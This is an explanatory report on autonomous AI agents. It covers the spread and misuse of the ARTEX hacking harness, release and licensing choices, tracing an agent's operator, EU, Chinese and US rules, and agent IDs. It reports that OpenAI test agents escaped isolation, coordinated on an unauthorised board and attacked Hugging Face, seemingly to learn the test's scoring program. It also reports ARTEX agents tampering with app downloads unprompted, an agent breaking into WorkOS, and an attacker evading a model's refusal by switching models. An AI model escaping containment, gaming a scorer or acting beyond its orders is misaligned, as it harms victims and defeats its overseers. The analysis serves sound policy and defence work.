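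Much of the money around Moltbook came from promotion. A cryptocurrency called MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800% in a day. Somebody created a RATHBUN coin an hour or two after the matplotlib story began to spread, and Shambaugh suspects opportunists unconnected to the agent. People can profit from an agent's fame through such coins, but the coins are not evidence that an agent earned anything or could spend it without help.

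MJ Rathbun is the best evidence from real use that an agent can manage without close supervision. If its operator's account is true, the agent worked for days with only five-to-ten-word messages from the operator. But the operator had supplied its machine, accounts and access to models, and its GitHub account went quiet after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down. Most agents on Moltbook did not last that long. Of 629 accounts that Ning Li classed as autonomous in the first period, 474 posted nothing in the next. Li suspects their operators had abandoned them. Some may have stopped because nobody logged them in again after the outage, which would also show how much they depended on a person.

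None of these agents is known to have covered its own costs. A developer who claims that an agent does could prove much of the claim by publishing the agent's wallet address. Payments on most blockchains are public, so outsiders could check whether the agent's income exceeded its bills over several months and look for signs of whether the money came from customers or the developer.

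## Publishing an agent's code and trying to withdraw it

MJ Rathbun's operator could shut the agent down because they controlled the machine it ran on. A developer who publishes an agent's code can't shut down other people's copies, so they have to make most of the decisions that affect safety before the release.

### What to publish and how quickly

An agent's loop is the part that helps a malicious user least, because any competent programmer could write one. BabyAGI's was a short script. The tools, the prompts that explain them to the model, and the installer save far more work. A developer who fears misuse can publish only the loop, but few honest users will bother with an agent that comes without tools.

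The developer also has to choose how people get the code.

| Release method | What the developer can do about misuse | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | Publish a fix and hope people install it | None at first |
| In stages | Hold back the next stage | Slower feedback, and somebody has to look for misuse |
| Download for approved people | Turn applicants away | Time spent on checks, which a single leak defeats |
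| Hosted service | Suspend users and change the agent for everyone | Server bills and responsibility for users' data |

OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, from the smallest version in February to the largest in November, and looked for misuse between stages. A staged release only works if the developer hears about misuse before the next stage begins. Attackers were using ARTEX, a hacking agent, within about five weeks of its release, but the first prominent report of an attack came after more than ten weeks. A developer releasing it in monthly stages would have published two more stages before that report.

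### Licences

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which is under 200 words long. It lets anyone use, copy, change and sell the software for any purpose, provided they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. The software comes "as is", with no warranty, and the licence disclaims liability for damage, though the law may limit how far this protects a developer. Contributors and company lawyers already know the licence, so nobody has to study it before trying the code.

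A developer who objects to certain uses can forbid them instead. BigScience, a research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM in 2022 under a licence that bans listed harmful uses and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the same ban. Code released under such a licence is not open source in the usual sense, because the Open Source Initiative's definition rules out restrictions on fields of use. These clauses can also inconvenience honest users. The programmer Douglas Crockford required that some of his software be used "for Good, not Evil", and the volunteers who maintain the operating system Debian classed that licence as non-free.

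A licence term that forbids hacking without permission probably does little to stop someone who already risks prison for it, and a developer can't sue somebody they can't identify. But the term would at least let the developer ask GitHub to remove a fork whose publisher advertises it for unauthorised hacking. Without such a term, forks of an open-source project are normally lawful even after the developer withdraws the original, so the developer has no copyright complaint against them.

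### Safety documentation

Few developers publish the results of safety tests on their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents and found that 25 disclosed no internal safety results and 23 had no information about testing by outsiders. The researchers selected agents partly by public interest and company size, so most are commercial products and hardly any are hobby projects. The index therefore can't show how often hobbyists test their agents. Hobbyists have less money for testing than these companies, and no customers asking to see the results.

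A hobbyist without a laboratory can still write useful documentation. It could list what the agent can do by default, which models the developer tried it with, what went wrong, and how to stop it. OpenClaw publishes much of this, and its code has had an outside audit. Such documents help users who want to be careful, but they have no effect on someone who intends harm. A statement of the software's purpose, which ARTEX had, has no effect on such a person either.

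### How ARTEX spread

ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which a company authorises a simulated attack on its own systems to find their weaknesses. Like OpenClaw, it is a harness that needs a separate model. The operator describes a target and a goal in ordinary language. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*, one model breaks the goal into objectives that the program can check, planner and worker agents pursue them, and a reporting agent reports the findings to the operator.

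The GitHub user Autumn-27 published ARTEX on 26 July 2026, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026). The developer said it was for authorised testing within a defined scope. In *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), a public notice dated 13 November, the FBI estimates that ARTEX gained 1,500 to 2,000 stars in ten weeks. OpenClaw had more than a hundred times as many stars by March, so a project can do serious harm without being famous.

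Help Net Security also reports that the code had more than 12,000 forks by the time the developer withdrew it. That would be at least six forks for every star, whereas OpenClaw had about five stars for every fork. People who want a copy of a hacking tool may prefer not to bookmark it publicly with a star, or either the fork count or the star count could be wrong.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
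| 26 July | Autumn-27 publishes ARTEX |
| August | Earliest malicious use known to the FBI |
| Late September to early October | Attacks on South Korean financial companies |
| 7 October | The security company CrowdStrike reports those attacks |
| 8 October | The developer withdraws the code |
| 15 October | Attackers use ConnectWise's access to enter its customers' accounts |
| 17 October | A group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA starts using ARTEX |
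| 13 November | The FBI publishes its notice |
| 25 November | Microsoft names six groups that use ARTEX |

The South Korean attacks exposed the personal information of about 67,000 people, according to the FBI. CrowdStrike thinks one person in China probably carried them out for money.

State-backed groups also adopted ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft lists six such groups, associating four with China and two with North Korea. Microsoft's wider list includes both state-sponsored and financially motivated attackers. One of the six is Salt Typhoon, which had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies by the end of 2024, long before ARTEX existed.

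VAPOR PANDA targeted more than 200 organisations in 11 days, and most seem to have resisted the attacks. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine of them, or fewer than 5%, but the real success rate may be higher because some cases may be unconfirmed. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that a human operator gave the agents instructions in Mandarin throughout.

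### What Check Point found in the attackers' databases

Some ARTEX users were careless with their own security. The security company Check Point found ten ARTEX consoles where anyone could read the complete databases, including the operators' instructions and the agents' messages. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) summarises the databases' contents.

In one campaign, an operator gave agents 292 objectives, all aimed at stealing cryptocurrency, and then left them alone. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and recorded 230 findings, some of them serious. They also tampered with a cryptocurrency service's app downloads without being told to. The operator earned nothing, although some agents reported successful thefts because a server had returned "success".

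Another, more successful operator wanted certificates that Apple issues to app developers, which criminals can resell, and ran two consoles against ten shops for about two weeks. The operator's messages were mostly questions such as "What's the progress?" The agents collected more than 300 certificates, three of which passed every usability check. Check Point put the cost of the model at between $700 and $1,500, which is roughly $230 to $500 for each working certificate.

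The two campaigns suggest that ARTEX can do much of an attacker's work but can't yet replace the judgment needed to make money from a break-in. This is uncertain, because attackers who leave their databases open to the internet may be less skilled than those who don't.

According to *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026), Amazon described an operation in which groups with links to China used ARTEX to steal keys for AI models, then used the stolen keys to power the search for more. This is closer to an agent covering its own costs than anything on Moltbook, though people organised the operation and the victims were paying.

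### Which models the attackers chose

The FBI found that Chinese models were the most common on consoles run by attackers, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated. It says this is because the models are capable and fairly cheap, and showed no observable guardrails when the operator presented the job as penetration testing. An honest tester would describe the job the same way, so a model that refused all such requests would be useless for ARTEX's stated purpose.

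American models appeared in three of Check Point's ten databases. The researchers saw guardrails triggered only in Anthropic's Opus 5.5, and the operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. The refusals worked, but the attacker had to do little more than change settings to get around them, because ARTEX accepts almost any model, including capable open-weight ones.

Ten databases is a small sample, and the FBI's finding may be based partly on the same ones. Attackers have also used American models. The person behind the South Korean attacks relied mainly on DeepSeek but also ran Claude Code and Grok, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online*.

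### Where the accounts differ

The largest disagreement concerns ConnectWise, a company that sells software to firms that manage other businesses' computers. Its backup product has standing permission to read and write data in customers' Microsoft 365 tenants (each organisation's section of the service). Attackers took over that permission in October. The FBI says this "enabled access to more than 2,250 downstream tenants".

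Microsoft's figure counts the more than 2,250 tenants that the group tried to sign in to, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft*. CNA's *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack, Microsoft says* reports that most of the group's targeting failed. The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised access to at least 162 tenants, according to Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026). Huntress also found nearly 1,000 accounts with sign-in attempts from the attackers' address, more than 300 of them successful.

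The FBI may have meant that the stolen permission would have worked at 2,250 tenants, but a reader could easily take the sentence to mean that attackers got into all of them. On the published evidence, "at least 162" is the safest figure. The true number is probably higher, since Huntress can only see the organisations it monitors.

Press reports have also linked the most quoted measure of ARTEX's speed, 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, to the ConnectWise customers. ABC News' *What is ARTEX and why is the AI-powered hacking tool such a* links it instead to an attack on 327 accounts, in which Microsoft saw no successful logins.

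The FBI's count of more than 1,600 exposed consoles can also be misread. Greig credits it to Censys, but Censys reported 1,465, and Check Point's 1,608 is a better match. Check Point counted 2,557 systems in total that had hosted ARTEX at some point. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, about 650 of Censys's hosts are in two blocks of identically configured machines, which leaves about 815 that look separate.

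Some of the exposed consoles may belong to authorised testers, Silas Cutler of Censys told TechCrunch, according to UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online*. Censys found other software that it classes as a threat on 155 of the hosts, or 10.6%, but that software includes ScopeSentry, a scanner by ARTEX's developer that a legitimate tester might well use. However, none of these scans can detect a console behind a firewall, where a competent attacker would put it.

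### What the withdrawal achieved

A day after CrowdStrike's report, the developer, Autumn-27, denied any part in the attacks and wrote that the project "will no longer be updated and will be converted to closed source" (Phillips, 2026, *FBI warns cybercriminals are using AI to hack companies*).

By then other people had the code. VAPOR PANDA started using ARTEX nine days after the developer withdrew it. The security company Infrawatch saw the number of ARTEX servers rise sharply in early November, and on 24 November it counted more than 130 variants. Some variants had new names or had their interface translated from Chinese into other languages. The translations made the tool available to people who could not have used the original.

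It is hard to say whether withdrawal slowed any of this. The October attacks brought ARTEX a lot of publicity, so the number of servers might have risen even faster if the original had stayed up. Shivam writes in *ARTEX explained* that the case raises questions about how far open-source security tools can be restricted once a wider community has adopted them. Withdrawal in the first week, before most people had heard of ARTEX, might have worked better, but the developer had no public reports of attacks to act on then.

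The withdrawal ended official maintenance. An honest tester who wants a current version must now either trust a stranger's fork, which could contain malicious code, or pay for ARTEX Pro. The Chinese security company ThreatBook began selling access to that version in November, when it claimed ownership of ARTEX. Microsoft does not link the company to the attacks.

Autumn-27 might have helped defenders more by also describing the traces ARTEX leaves in a network's logs. By default, ARTEX does not try to hide, and Microsoft says it sometimes sends out recognisable signs of the tools it uses. Attackers can change some of those signs, but not all attackers would.

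### Whether ARTEX gave attackers anything new

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the risk of releasing a model is its marginal risk, meaning the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. They propose estimating this by naming a specific threat, establishing how serious it is without the release and how well existing defences cope, looking for evidence that the release makes it worse, and asking how easily defenders could adapt. They found that most earlier studies of misuse had not made this comparison. They wrote about models, but the same questions apply to a harness.

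Much of the evidence suggests that ARTEX added little to the threat of a break-in at an ordinary company. Microsoft says that it introduces no new attack techniques and relies on existing tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that Google's researchers made a similar point about all such agents. They said that the mechanics of the intrusions are the same, but their speed and scale have changed.

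Attackers also had alternatives to ARTEX. HexStrike AI, which connects models to about 150 security tools, was already on GitHub in September 2025, when Check Point warned that criminals were discussing it. Resecurity's *When AI Becomes the Attacker* lists seven comparable agents, including PentAGI and Strix. Censys found another, CyberStrikeAI, on 70 of the hosts that ran ARTEX. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that some attackers have written their own harnesses. It also cites Google's finding that disclosed flaws and working exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026. ARTEX was public for only the last five weeks of that period, so it can't explain most of the rise.

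The evidence on the other side is mainly about skill. The FBI says that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told ABC News that would-be hackers used to have the intent without the ability, and that now "you only need the intent to be successful". He exaggerates, since the cryptocurrency thief had the intent and earned nothing. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, says more carefully that attacks once possible only in theory are now happening at scale, and that criminals with few resources are carrying out some of them.

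Attackers also chose ARTEX when they could have used something else, so they presumably found it better or easier to use. Nobody appears to have measured that advantage, which is ARTEX's marginal contribution. A researcher could give novices either ARTEX or an older agent such as HexStrike, with the same model, and compare how far each group gets in attacking a practice network. Without such a test, the most defensible view is that ARTEX added some risk, more of it through unskilled criminals than through groups like Salt Typhoon, and that much of the harm would have happened anyway with another harness.

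This kind of reasoning can mislead if every developer uses it. In an invented example, there are six equally popular hacking agents, and 95% of the people who lose access to one switch to another. Withdrawing any one agent would reduce the number of attackers by less than 1%, so each developer could truthfully say that their release makes almost no difference. Yet if none of the six had published, everyone who couldn't write a harness would have had nothing to use. The alternatives that make ARTEX look harmless likewise exist because earlier developers chose to publish them.

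### The case for restraint

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger et al., 2023) argues that some future models may be too dangerous to publish. A developer can't take a release back, and anyone with the model can remove its safeguards. If the possible harm is extreme, the paper recommends that developers look for other ways to get the benefits of openness, such as staged release or access for approved researchers.

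ARTEX strongly supports their point about irreversibility. It supports the rest of their argument less, because the known harm is serious but far from extreme, and because a harness is easier to build than a model. Very few organisations can train a leading model, so if they all keep theirs private, outsiders have to wait. A few good programmers can build a harness, perhaps in weeks, so one developer keeping a harness private delays others less.

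However, a published harness can become more dangerous without anyone changing it. Existing copies of ARTEX will work with next year's models, which will probably be better at distinguishing a real theft from a server's "success" message. A developer who publishes a hacking agent because it was clumsy in tests has tested only the weakest version its users will ever run.

A hosted service would have restrained ARTEX's users more than any other alternative. It could require each customer to prove that they own the target, for instance by placing a code on the website they want to test. An attacker can delete such a check from downloadable software, perhaps by asking a coding agent to do it, but not from a hosted service. However, honest customers would have to let an anonymous developer see the weaknesses it found in their systems, and many would sensibly refuse.

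### The case for openness

Supporters of open release say that public code lets anyone inspect a tool and learn to recognise it. This happened to some extent with ARTEX. Microsoft could explain how the tool's parts work together, and Google has deployed rules that detect its use. Security teams have less information about private tools. Google learned about one attacker's custom harness because the attacker had left a server exposed. If ARTEX had never been released, its most capable users might have written private harnesses that outsiders could not study.

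Defenders can also use such tools to test their own systems. In iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks*, Mohammad Osama, who wrote HexStrike AI, says that attackers will use automation to exploit new flaws sooner, but that defenders can use the same technology to detect attacks and install fixes faster. The software company WorkOS began testing its own systems with ARTEX after a researcher's ARTEX agent accidentally broke into one of its internal sales applications.

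Finding a weakness doesn't fix it. GitGuardian, which searches public code for leaked passwords and keys, says that about 64% of the working ones it found in 2022 still worked four years later. Most owners had not cancelled them, though this usually takes far less effort than rebuilding an insecure system. An attacker with ARTEX can act on a discovery within minutes, so a tool that speeds up discovery for both sides probably helps attackers more until organisations fix weaknesses faster.

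A free agent also makes testing available to people who can't afford a professional test, such as the only computer technician at a small charity. The agent's simplicity helps that technician, but it worries the FBI because an unskilled criminal could use the agent too.

The last argument is that openness keeps power from concentrating in a few large companies and governments. ARTEX is a poor example of this. State-backed groups, which had skilled staff to direct it, used it alongside petty criminals. Withdrawing it did not spread power either, because one company now sells the commercial version while attackers keep using free copies.

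### A failure behind closed doors

An agent can escape containment even if its developer never releases it. From 11 to 13 July 2026, two weeks before ARTEX appeared, unreleased agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked.

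The accident at WorkOS was similar but smaller. The researcher was also running a hacking test, and the agent also escaped an environment meant to isolate it. In both cases the people in charge intended no harm to the victim, so the choice between an open and a closed licence would not have made a difference, though a better sandbox might have.

The two kinds of development differ more in what happened next. OpenAI controlled all of its agents and could try to contain them once it knew about the attack, but it didn't know until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. A closed developer's control therefore depends on its monitoring. Outsiders also relied on OpenAI for much of the evidence, whereas anyone can download and examine a fork of ARTEX.

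The Hugging Face breach shows that closed development can be unsafe, but it doesn't justify publishing a hacking agent. OpenAI's agents attacked because of a failure in one company's test, which that company could stop. ARTEX's developer couldn't stop VAPOR PANDA, and the researcher who deleted the data taken from WorkOS could confirm the deletion of only one copy.

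## Who answers for an agent and who can stop it

Several parties besides the developer have some control over a running copy of a published agent. The operator, the websites the agent uses, the hosting company and the company that runs the model can each stop at least part of what the agent does, but only the operator can see all of it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can stop | What continues anyway |
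|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything the harness records | The whole agent | Messages and posts already sent |
| Developer of the code | Usually nothing about a particular copy | Future updates | The copy itself |
| Model provider | Prompts, answers and the customer's account | That account's access to the model | The agent, if the operator connects another model |
| Hosting company | The customer's details and the server's connections | The server | The agent, if the operator moves its files |
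| Skill registry | The publisher and the number of downloads | New downloads | Copies already installed |
| Website the agent uses | The agent's account, network address and activity there | The account | Whatever the agent does elsewhere |

### Following one harmful act

Suppose an agent uses a free blogging site to publish an article accusing a named plumber of stealing from his customers. The agent runs on a rented server and uses a rented model. Its operator is anonymous.

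The plumber can see the article and a pen name. He complains to the blogging site, which can delete the article and suspend the account. The site also has an email address and the network address the account connected from, but it may refuse to give him either without a court order. The network address leads to the hosting company, which can shut down the server and knows who pays for it. If that company is in another country, he may need a second court order there.

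The model provider has the most useful evidence, because its logs could show whether the operator asked for the article. Nobody could establish that from outside in the matplotlib case. But outsiders can't tell from the article which company's model wrote it, and the provider can see the request but not what the agent did with the answer. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) calls this the observability gap. The harness developer and the skill registry probably can't help, since neither has a record that connects a particular copy to the article.

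Chocron and colleagues think that investigators can already solve individual cases by combining such records with court orders. They worry that agents can cause new incidents much faster than investigators can handle them, because each case needs its own investigation across several organisations. Hiring lawyers in two countries could also easily cost the plumber more than he lost.

Large companies can also have trouble tracing an agent to its operator. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face had no standard way to trace the traffic to OpenAI. The two companies investigated separately, and the source became clear only when they connected their findings.

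To close this gap, the researchers propose that an authorised body, such as the police or a website's abuse team, place a distinctive piece of text where the agent will read it. In the plumber's case, this could be an unusual reference number in a reply to the article. When the agent reads the reply, the number enters a prompt and therefore the provider's logs. The authorised body then asks providers to search their logs from a narrow period for the number, and the provider that finds it can identify the account. For operators who try to hide, the researchers use signals in the text's subject and style instead of an exact string.

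Exact strings worked almost perfectly in the tests with cooperative set-ups. The tests used synthetic conversations, stored web pages and practice hacking targets, so they don't show how well the method would work on a provider's live service. The method also requires the agent to keep reading, because an agent that published the article and never looked at the replies would leave nothing to search for.

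The method works when a company hosts the open-weight model, but not when the operator runs it on their own machine, because then no model provider has logs. The plumber would have to rely on the blogging site's records and perhaps on the operator's internet provider.

### What European law requires

If the plumber does find the operator, he can sue under his country's ordinary defamation law. Three newer EU laws deal mainly with software suppliers, and all three are less strict about free open-source work than about commercial products.

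Article 2(12) of the AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences. The exemption doesn't cover practices the Act bans, uses it classes as high-risk (such as screening job applicants) or systems that fall under Article 50. The last exception matters most for an agent like OpenClaw. Under Article 50, suppliers must design systems meant to deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. An agent that answers strangers' emails could fall under that rule even though its code is open-source.

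The rule applies less clearly to a hobbyist, because the Act counts a system as placed on the market only if it is supplied as part of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays for it. The Act also places no duties on private individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes. The plumber's operator may therefore have broken defamation law without breaking the AI Act.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security rules for software and connected devices. According to Jones Day's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), manufacturers' duty to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents within 24 hours began on 11 September 2026, and most other duties start on 11 December 2027. From then, manufacturers must also assess a product's risks and ship it with secure default settings. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*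 (2026) adds that manufacturers must generally support a product for at least five years.

Free software that nobody supplies commercially is generally outside the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. Open Source For You's *EU Clarifies CRA Rules For Non Commercial Open Source* reports that selling the software or offering a paid enterprise edition counts as commercial activity under the European Commission's July guidance. A hobbyist can usually accept donations and stay outside the Act, but according to Sorena, donations can count as a price if, for example, only donors get updates. The guidance doesn't bind courts, though Jones Day expects the authorities that enforce the Act to follow it.

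The Act places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source software, which it calls stewards. Springlex's copy of the legal text, *Article 24 Obligations of open-source software stewards*, defines a steward as a legal person, other than a manufacturer, that gives sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. A steward must have a documented policy that encourages secure development and the proper handling of vulnerabilities. The Linux Foundation notes that it must also cooperate with the authorities on request. The Act exempts stewards from administrative fines.

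The OpenClaw Foundation seems to fit this definition, since it exists to maintain free software that companies build products on. If so, it could leave the sandbox off by default, while a company that sold the same software in Europe might have to turn it on. But the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* lists the question of who counts as a steward among the industry's unresolved concerns.

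Individual volunteers have less to worry about. Linklaters' *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, which discusses the March draft of the guidance, explains that responsibility lies with whoever publishes and effectively controls a project, and that permission to change the code isn't enough to make somebody responsible.

### Who pays for damage

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), sets out when an injured person can claim compensation from a supplier without proving negligence. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The directive binds governments, so people will bring claims under the national laws that implement it. It does not apply to free and open-source software "developed or supplied outside the course of a commercial activity".

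Suppose a company starts selling a hosted copy of OpenClaw in January 2027, and the agent deletes a customer's family photographs. The Directive counts this loss as damage because the customer doesn't use the photographs professionally. The customer has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but the court must presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. The company can't avoid liability through its terms of service. It also can't blame a fault in OpenClaw's code, because a manufacturer is liable for the components it builds into its product. It could ask the court to reduce the award if the customer had carelessly approved the deletion.

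The company would probably also be liable for what the agent learned after the sale. Courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning, and a manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared later if the defect came from software it still controls. A manufacturer usually still controls a hosted service but may not control a copy on somebody's own computer.

The Directive covers only some of the harm that agents cause. If the agent had leaked the photographs instead of deleting them, the leak itself would not count as damage, although the customer might have a claim under data protection law. Damage to the plumber's reputation isn't covered either, unless he suffered medically recognised psychological harm. Lost business files are also excluded, so a freelancer whose agent deleted a client's work would have to rely on contract law.

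| | Hobbyist who publishes for free | OpenClaw Foundation | Company selling a hosted copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Mostly exempt, though Article 50 is uncertain | Mostly exempt, but Article 50 may apply | Loses the exemption if it charges |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Outside | Probably a steward | A manufacturer if it supplies an app, but a service used only through a browser may be outside |
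| Product Liability Directive | Excluded | Excluded while supply is non-commercial | Liable for defects, including those in OpenClaw's code |

A hobbyist can move into the third column unintentionally. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. Someone who substantially changes OpenClaw and supplies the result commercially also takes on a manufacturer's liability for it.

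These rules put most of the pressure on companies that can afford to comply, which seems reasonable to volunteers who publish weekend projects. They also mean that a person harmed by an agent released for free has, at most, a claim against its operator, who may be impossible to find or unable to pay.

### China and the United States

In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict the use of OpenClaw in state agencies, state-owned companies and banks. It cited the risk of data being deleted or leaked, and the software's energy use. The industry ministry had already warned that a badly configured copy could expose users to attacks, according to iTnews' *OpenClaw founder joins OpenAI*.

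At the same time, local governments in several technology and manufacturing hubs announced measures to build an industry around OpenClaw. In early February thousands of people attended a training session run by a research centre under Shenzhen's health commission, Infosecurity Magazine reports. Supporting the industry doesn't necessarily conflict with the restrictions, because a city can help companies that build on OpenClaw and still keep it off its own office computers. The Shenzhen session is harder to reconcile with them, because it promoted OpenClaw for health care, where leaked records could do a lot of harm.

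On 8 May three central bodies issued guidelines on agents in general. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) reports that the guidelines call for security measures and technical standards and list 19 uses to encourage. According to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*, high-risk sectors such as health care will have mandatory standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves. The document's official title translates as "Implementation Opinions", although that article calls it regulations. Implementation opinions usually set policy for officials, who then write the binding rules.

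The authorities also plan a national platform that registers agents and gives each a digital ID. In June, Cao (2026) reported in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* on a national standard for agent connectivity that uses such IDs.

Chinese companies have also made voluntary promises. In July, the China Internet Association released a pact on agents and personal data, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026). Twenty organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, issued a broader pact in November. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists its eight measures, which include security and user protection but also faster adoption of agents in industry.

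*Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reported that the companies behind the two chatbots had announced they would close their "AI agents" on 15 July, when rules on human-like AI services took effect. This much-discussed change has little to do with software like OpenClaw, because the agents were chat characters. Some users objected because they had kept the characters as long-term companions.

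The United States has relied more on voluntary standards. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which includes CAISI, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative. It covers industry standards, open protocols, and research into agents' security and identity. NIST's cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how organisations could identify agents and control what they may access. NIST can't compel developers to adopt any of this, but hobbyists could still end up using its standards if the libraries and services they rely on implement them.

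### The OpenClaw Foundation

OpenAI was already sponsoring OpenClaw in February 2026, when Steinberger announced his new job at OpenAI and plans for a foundation. By the summer, the OpenClaw Foundation had announced that it was a 501(c)(3) non-profit, the US tax status for charities. Its stated purpose is to keep OpenClaw "MIT licensed, open, and independent".

The OpenClaw Foundation named the University of Michigan as its largest donor and OpenAI as a major one, alongside Offline Holdings and Lobster Computer Company. It had hired six engineers and four operations staff. Other companies contribute staff or services. Red Hat, which already had a core maintainer on the project, became a sponsor in September (Watt, 2026, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation to advance an open future*).

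The announcement says that Steinberger will keep making the main decisions, "especially the technical ones", and that the Foundation will handle governance, funding and paying the maintainers. He also leads Claw Labs, a team inside OpenAI that works on improvements the two products share. OpenAI has committed to keeping OpenClaw open and independent.

Steinberger makes OpenClaw's technical decisions and works for OpenAI, which sells models to OpenClaw's users. He has correctly argued that OpenAI hired him, not OpenClaw, and that the Foundation has sponsors rather than owners. But he could still favour OpenAI without meaning to, for instance by testing new features mainly with its models. A decision against OpenAI's commercial interests, such as a default setting that sent users to a rival's cheaper model, would be better evidence of OpenClaw's independence.

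The announcement gives no sums, bylaws or list of directors, so outsiders can't tell from it who could overrule him. American charities normally have to file public annual returns, which should eventually show the Foundation's income and directors. The announcement claims that "4.5 million new claws" appear every week. That is nine times the half a million systems OpenClaw's press page cited in June, so a "claw" presumably isn't an installed copy in use.

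The MIT licence limits the damage if the Foundation loses its independence, since anyone can take the code and continue developing it without the Foundation. But the Foundation, like ARTEX's developer, cannot control existing copies.

### Identifiers and registration

The plumber's search would have been shorter if the agent had carried an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, roughly one user's conversation with it. The ID includes a unique string and contains or links to other information, such as safety certificates or past incidents. The paper compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which lets an inspector look up the history of one plane.

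In one example from Chan and colleagues, a shopping agent malfunctions and floods discussion forums with messages. Each forum can block it, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If it shows the same ID everywhere, the forums can report it to the company that runs it, which can shut it down. In another example, a scammer's agent starts further agents at several companies to make phone calls. Each new agent's ID links to the ID of the agent that started it, so investigators can work back from a single call to the person behind all of them. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might manage this without IDs by tracing network addresses, in which case the IDs would only save time.

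The ID has to belong to one agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that two agents built from the same model release share a model hash, a short code calculated from the model's weights. The hash can identify an agent's model, but thousands of operators may use that model. The paper favors identifiers that software generates cryptographically, without a central provider. These are unique, but an operator who can generate one can presumably generate another after the first gets a bad reputation.

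Somebody trustworthy therefore has to issue the ID and know who received it. A company that hosts agents can do this for its own customers. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that self-hosted agents have no comparable issuer, and that nobody they deal with can force them to carry an ID. Most copies of OpenClaw are self-hosted. Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service for such agents, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates behind secure connections. But Let's Encrypt checks only that the applicant controls the website, so an agent ID issued the same way would not reveal who the operator was.

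Websites could put pressure on operators by giving better service to agents that have IDs, much as web browsers began warning users about sites without secure connections. But a website must first know that a visitor is an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) observes that a service used only by agents can easily demand IDs, while one that also serves people or ordinary programs may struggle to. IDs would therefore probably work better for large payments, where banks already check customers' identities, than for blogs or code repositories. On the plumber's blogging site, an account with no ID would look the same as any human user's account.

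IDs also reduce privacy. If an agent shows the same ID to its operator's bank, their doctor's website and a political forum, anyone who obtains the three sites' records can connect the visits, much as advertisers use cookies to track people across the web. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could force a company to reveal who is behind an ID, and that services might rank people unfairly by their agents' histories. Attackers could also steal an ID and get its owner blamed for what they do.

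A new ID for each conversation would reduce the tracking but make an agent's offences harder to connect. One compromise is to keep a lasting record of who operates each agent but divide it so that no party can read it alone. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) describes China's national identity system as an example of this "split-knowledge binding", and argues that it can make agents accountable without making their operators' identities public. The protection for operators depends on the independence of the parties that hold the pieces, which is doubtful if the same government can give orders to all of them.

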